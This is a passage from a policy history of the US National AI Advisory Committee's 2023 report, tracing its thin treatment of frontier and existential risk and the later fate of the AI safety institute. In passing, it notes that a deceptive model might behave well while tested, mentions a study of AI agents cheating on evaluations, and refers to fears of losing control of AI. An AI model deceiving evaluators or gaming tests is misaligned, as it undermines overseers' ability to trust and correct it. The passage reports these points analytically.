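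Two bills in Congress came closer to what NAIAC had in mind, dealing with research partnerships more directly than the passage it had quoted from Biden's order. The *International Artificial Intelligence Research Partnership Act of 2024* proposed $20 million a year from 2025 to 2028 for research partnerships through the State Department. An early version of the Future of AI Innovation Act included an international coalition on AI standards and support for joint research with other countries. NAIAC was pleased that this bill cited its work as a foundation.

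## How far the report addressed frontier AI risk, and how it was received

Congress had told the committee to advise on progress toward artificial general intelligence, but the Year 1 report contains no such advice. The term appears only near the end, where NAIAC reprinted its list of duties. The members did not estimate how close general intelligence was, describe how experts disagreed about it, or explain why they had left the topic out.

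### Existential risk and frontier systems in the text

The report twice mentions existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The first mention is in the research chapter, where the committee wanted NAIIO to support research on how to govern AI. It hoped researchers would identify threats to civil rights and new kinds of harm from automation, including existential risks. It also asked for work on testing systems for safety. This request takes up part of one sub-point in a long list and has no budget.

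The second mention is in the international chapter, where the committee listed recent agreements with allies and said they created an opportunity to "reduce direct and existential risks of harm." The agreements give little support to that claim. One was a US-EU roadmap for measuring trustworthy AI, which might eventually help with dangerous systems. Others included a US-EU study of AI in hiring and logistics, and about $4 million in American and Australian research grants for problems such as drought and pandemic preparedness. The committee did not explain how any of these agreements would make a catastrophe less likely.

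Several of the report's practical proposals could have helped with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, though the committee made them for other purposes. The committee wanted NIST to build testbeds for comparing and evaluating AI systems. It also suggested developing sound methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. But the report lists red-teaming only as an optional task for a proposed body serving small and medium-sized organizations, and the most powerful models come from some of the largest companies in the world.

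The report came closest to addressing the committee's duty on general intelligence when it proposed an observatory to monitor the frontiers of AI research. In effect, the committee recommended that someone else do a job Congress had given the committee. This is partly understandable, since its 26 unpaid members had other careers and could hardly track a whole field, but they could still have reported what they knew in the spring of 2023.

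The committee mostly postponed its work on generative AI. It wrote that the technology had implications for education, medicine, democracy and national security, and promised to work on its opportunities and "guardrails" over the next two years. In the meantime, it suggested that deputy secretaries might discuss generative AI at their regular meetings.

In the report, the committee did not propose licensing AI developers, requiring them to test frontier models, or funding alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems reliably do what people intend. It wanted federal agencies to test AI systems for safety and make vendors back up their claims, but those checks would have applied to a frontier model only if an agency wanted to use it.

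### Was the focus on present harms justified?

The committee released its draft in late April 2023, about a month after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

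The committee could not have responded to the May statement in its April draft. The statement also gave no argument for the risk or estimate of it, so it is evidence only of how many leading figures were worried about extinction. But the worry was not new to the committee. The pause letter had been in the news for weeks, and Congress had mentioned general intelligence in a 2020 law.

There is a good case for the committee's priorities. General intelligence is part of only one of its thirteen duties, and most of the others concern funding, coordination, jobs and rights. Courts were already considering some of the harms in the report. For example, the Justice Department had taken part in a housing case over claims that screening software discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters.

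Federal capacity also matters for frontier risk. About half of the large agencies known to use AI had not published a list of their own systems, so the government was poorly prepared to license other organizations' systems. More money for NIST's testbeds and technical staff would have helped it examine dangerous models as well as biased ones. The government later created a body within NIST to test frontier models.

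The duty did not depend on believing the risk was large, which weakens this defense. The committee could have met it with a page explaining that general intelligence was probably decades away, or that the members could not agree. Several members were well placed to write that page. Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, James Manyika led Google Research, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research co-chaired the working group responsible for the subject.

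The ethics rules may have made stronger proposals awkward. A vote on licensing frontier developers would have affected these members' employers, so the members might have had to recuse themselves. There is no sign that this shaped the report, and the rules would have been much less of an obstacle to summarizing the science.

The committee's general approach also suited narrow systems better than frontier models. Its leaders wanted governance to start from a system's risks in a particular use. That works for a résumé filter, which has one use. A general-purpose model has a vast number of uses, and its developer never intended some of the worst, such as help with a cyberattack. Someone therefore has to find out what the model can do before anyone chooses a use for it.

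Compulsory measures were also politically feasible. Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The committee's emphasis on federal capacity is therefore easier to defend than its omission of general intelligence.

### What individual members wrote

Clark's signed statement at the back of the report best connects the report's modest proposals to frontier risk. "You can't manage what you can't measure," he wrote, and he described how AI companies apply this idea. When developers notice a strange or harmful trait in a model, they find a way to measure it and add that measurement to their regular tests, so they can see whether the trait is getting better or worse. Clark thought policymakers needed similar measurements of AI as a whole to design good rules.

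He did not mention extinction or general intelligence. His method could apply to either if someone can turn the worry into a test. That is easier for a skill such as finding software flaws than for a model's tendency to deceive its developers, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test.

Two other members from industry wrote about generative AI with more urgency than the main text did. Paula Goldman of Salesforce warned that it was advancing much faster than democracies usually make decisions, and hoped the committee would publish its findings as it went. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought companies should ask what they were building technology for and, in some cases, "whether we should build it at all," though none of the 24 recommended actions would have required them to do so.

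The sharpest criticism came from Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, and it concerned rights rather than extinction. They favored a rights-based approach modeled on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published in October 2022. They were pleased that the report referred to the Blueprint but called this "insufficient."

The committee's introduction does list "core beliefs" very close to the Blueprint's principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that an automated system is making a decision, and recourse to a human. But the committee did little to turn those beliefs into obligations. Nextgov pointed out in its coverage of the draft that neither the Blueprint nor the AI RMF was enforceable.

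The four members therefore asked Congress for legislation, starting with a comprehensive data privacy law. They also wanted audits with public participation, new protections for workers hired, monitored or fired by software, and for the law enforcement subcommittee to start work immediately. They argued that the government should put rights ahead of "corporate concerns" because AI companies had gathered so much money, data, computing power and talent. Data & Society, Haven's research institute, republished the text as *Member Perspective*.

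The members most concerned with present harms thought the committee had been too timid about those as well. Their statement complicates the usual picture of a choice between present harms and future ones.

### Official, press and outside reactions

When the committee delivered the report in June 2023, NIST welcomed it as support for the Biden administration's "comprehensive approach to AI-related risks and opportunities." This praise is weak evidence of the report's quality, since NIST administered the committee and stood to gain from its advice on funding.

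The committee left most of its work on managing emerging systems like generative AI for later, but some press coverage made the report sound more current than it was. Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) said the recommendations covered how to manage such systems. HSToday, a homeland security news site, similarly described a "full-court press" to stay ahead of technologies including generative AI. Government Technology gave more attention to the states, noting that Colorado, Connecticut and California had recently taken steps of their own.

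In *NIST Zeroes In on AI*, the law firm Akin Gump told its clients that the report was part of a wider effort at NIST to build trust in AI through better controls and to explore regulation. That fairly describes the direction of policy, though the committee itself relied mainly on voluntary standards and the government's buying power.

In October 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored regulating advanced AI, submitted a comment pressing the committee on its duty to advise on general intelligence, a subject missing from the report. The group had its own policy agenda, but the statute did impose this duty.

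### How the committee's position changed

By then the committee had begun to address the subject. It rearranged its working groups and held public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). This met Goldman's wish for faster work and partly provided the public debate that Haven and her colleagues had requested. In August 2023 the members heard from Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both of whom had signed the extinction statement.

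In October the committee issued its own statement on existential risk, saying that arguments about such risk should not "detract from" the need to deal with the risks AI already posed. This was a view about priorities that people who think extinction is a serious possibility could accept. The warning was also strange, because the committee's first report had mentioned existential risk only twice, in passing, so the subject had taken little space from other topics there.

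The committee separately published findings on AI's potential future risks. In the same month, it adopted several recommendations, which appear in NIST's *NAIAC document archive* (2025). One covered generative AI "away from the frontier." Another covered a "rights-respecting approach" to the AI RMF, which was much closer to what the four dissatisfied members had wanted.

Another October recommendation, *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems*, was more relevant to frontier models. The committee backed a safety institute at NIST, which launched the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November. The recommendation came too soon before the launch to have been its main cause, but in it the committee endorsed a permanent body for work it had barely discussed in the spring.

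The report also proposed a system for reporting incidents in which AI causes harm. Aviation and medicine have long used such systems, in which people report failures to a central body that looks for patterns no single airline or hospital would notice. This can produce evidence even while people disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. But it relies on harm that has already happened, so it offers less protection against a disaster that would be irreversible the first time.

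By May 2024, about a year after the Year 1 report, the committee was treating safety as a subject in its own right. It observed in *FINDINGS RECOMMENDATIONS AI Safety* (2024) that AI safety had become "a foremost concern" among policymakers and regulators in recent months.

On January 28, 2025, eight days into Trump's second term, committee members voted for a draft report with advice on ten areas of AI policy. They wanted to suggest early steps to strengthen American competitiveness and leadership, and to start a conversation with the administration's AI officials, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The draft listed competitiveness and innovation first among its five broad priorities, whereas the committee had put trustworthy AI first in 2023.

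### The committee in 2026

The committee still formally exists, but as of July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings. NIST was accepting nominations for new members but provided the names of current members only on request. It said members might have to advise on topics from Trump's AI Action Plan, such as innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

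The inaugural members' three-year terms would have ended in spring 2025 unless the Commerce Department reappointed them. Four others joined in September 2024, also for three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department names new National AI Advisory Committee members* (2024). Their terms should run until September 2027.

The Trump administration has ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). NAIAC has some protection because Congress created it by law, but it still has to meet to be useful.

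The next report was due by June 2026 under the law's three-year limit, counted from June 2023, unless the Year 2 report met the requirement. Whether it did is uncertain, because NIST lists the Year 2 report among the committee's "non-decisional documents," apart from its formal recommendations. Congress may revisit the requirement. A January 2026 hearing was meant to inform work on reauthorizing the 2020 Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

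### What became of the safety institute

The institute has lasted, but its name and purpose have changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). In 2026 NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). By November 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

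It continued to test frontier models under these names, though the testing depends on the developers' consent. In May 2026 the center had agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to examine models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. It had also renegotiated agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made under Biden.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's duties, which include evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center also assesses foreign systems for backdoors and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These examples of risks do not include people losing control of an AI system, which is central to many arguments about extinction. Some of the center's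 research comes close to that concern, including a study of AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The center had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence in a struggle among people close to Trump. This account comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary that relies partly on unnamed sources. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

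In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). At its first meeting, the group set up committees and a study of AI risks (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). Congress had given NAIAC a similar job almost six years earlier, but NAIAC consists of outside experts and normally has to meet in public.

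The center's independence was in doubt by November. The Associated Press reported that its staff answered informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). It also described the center as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).
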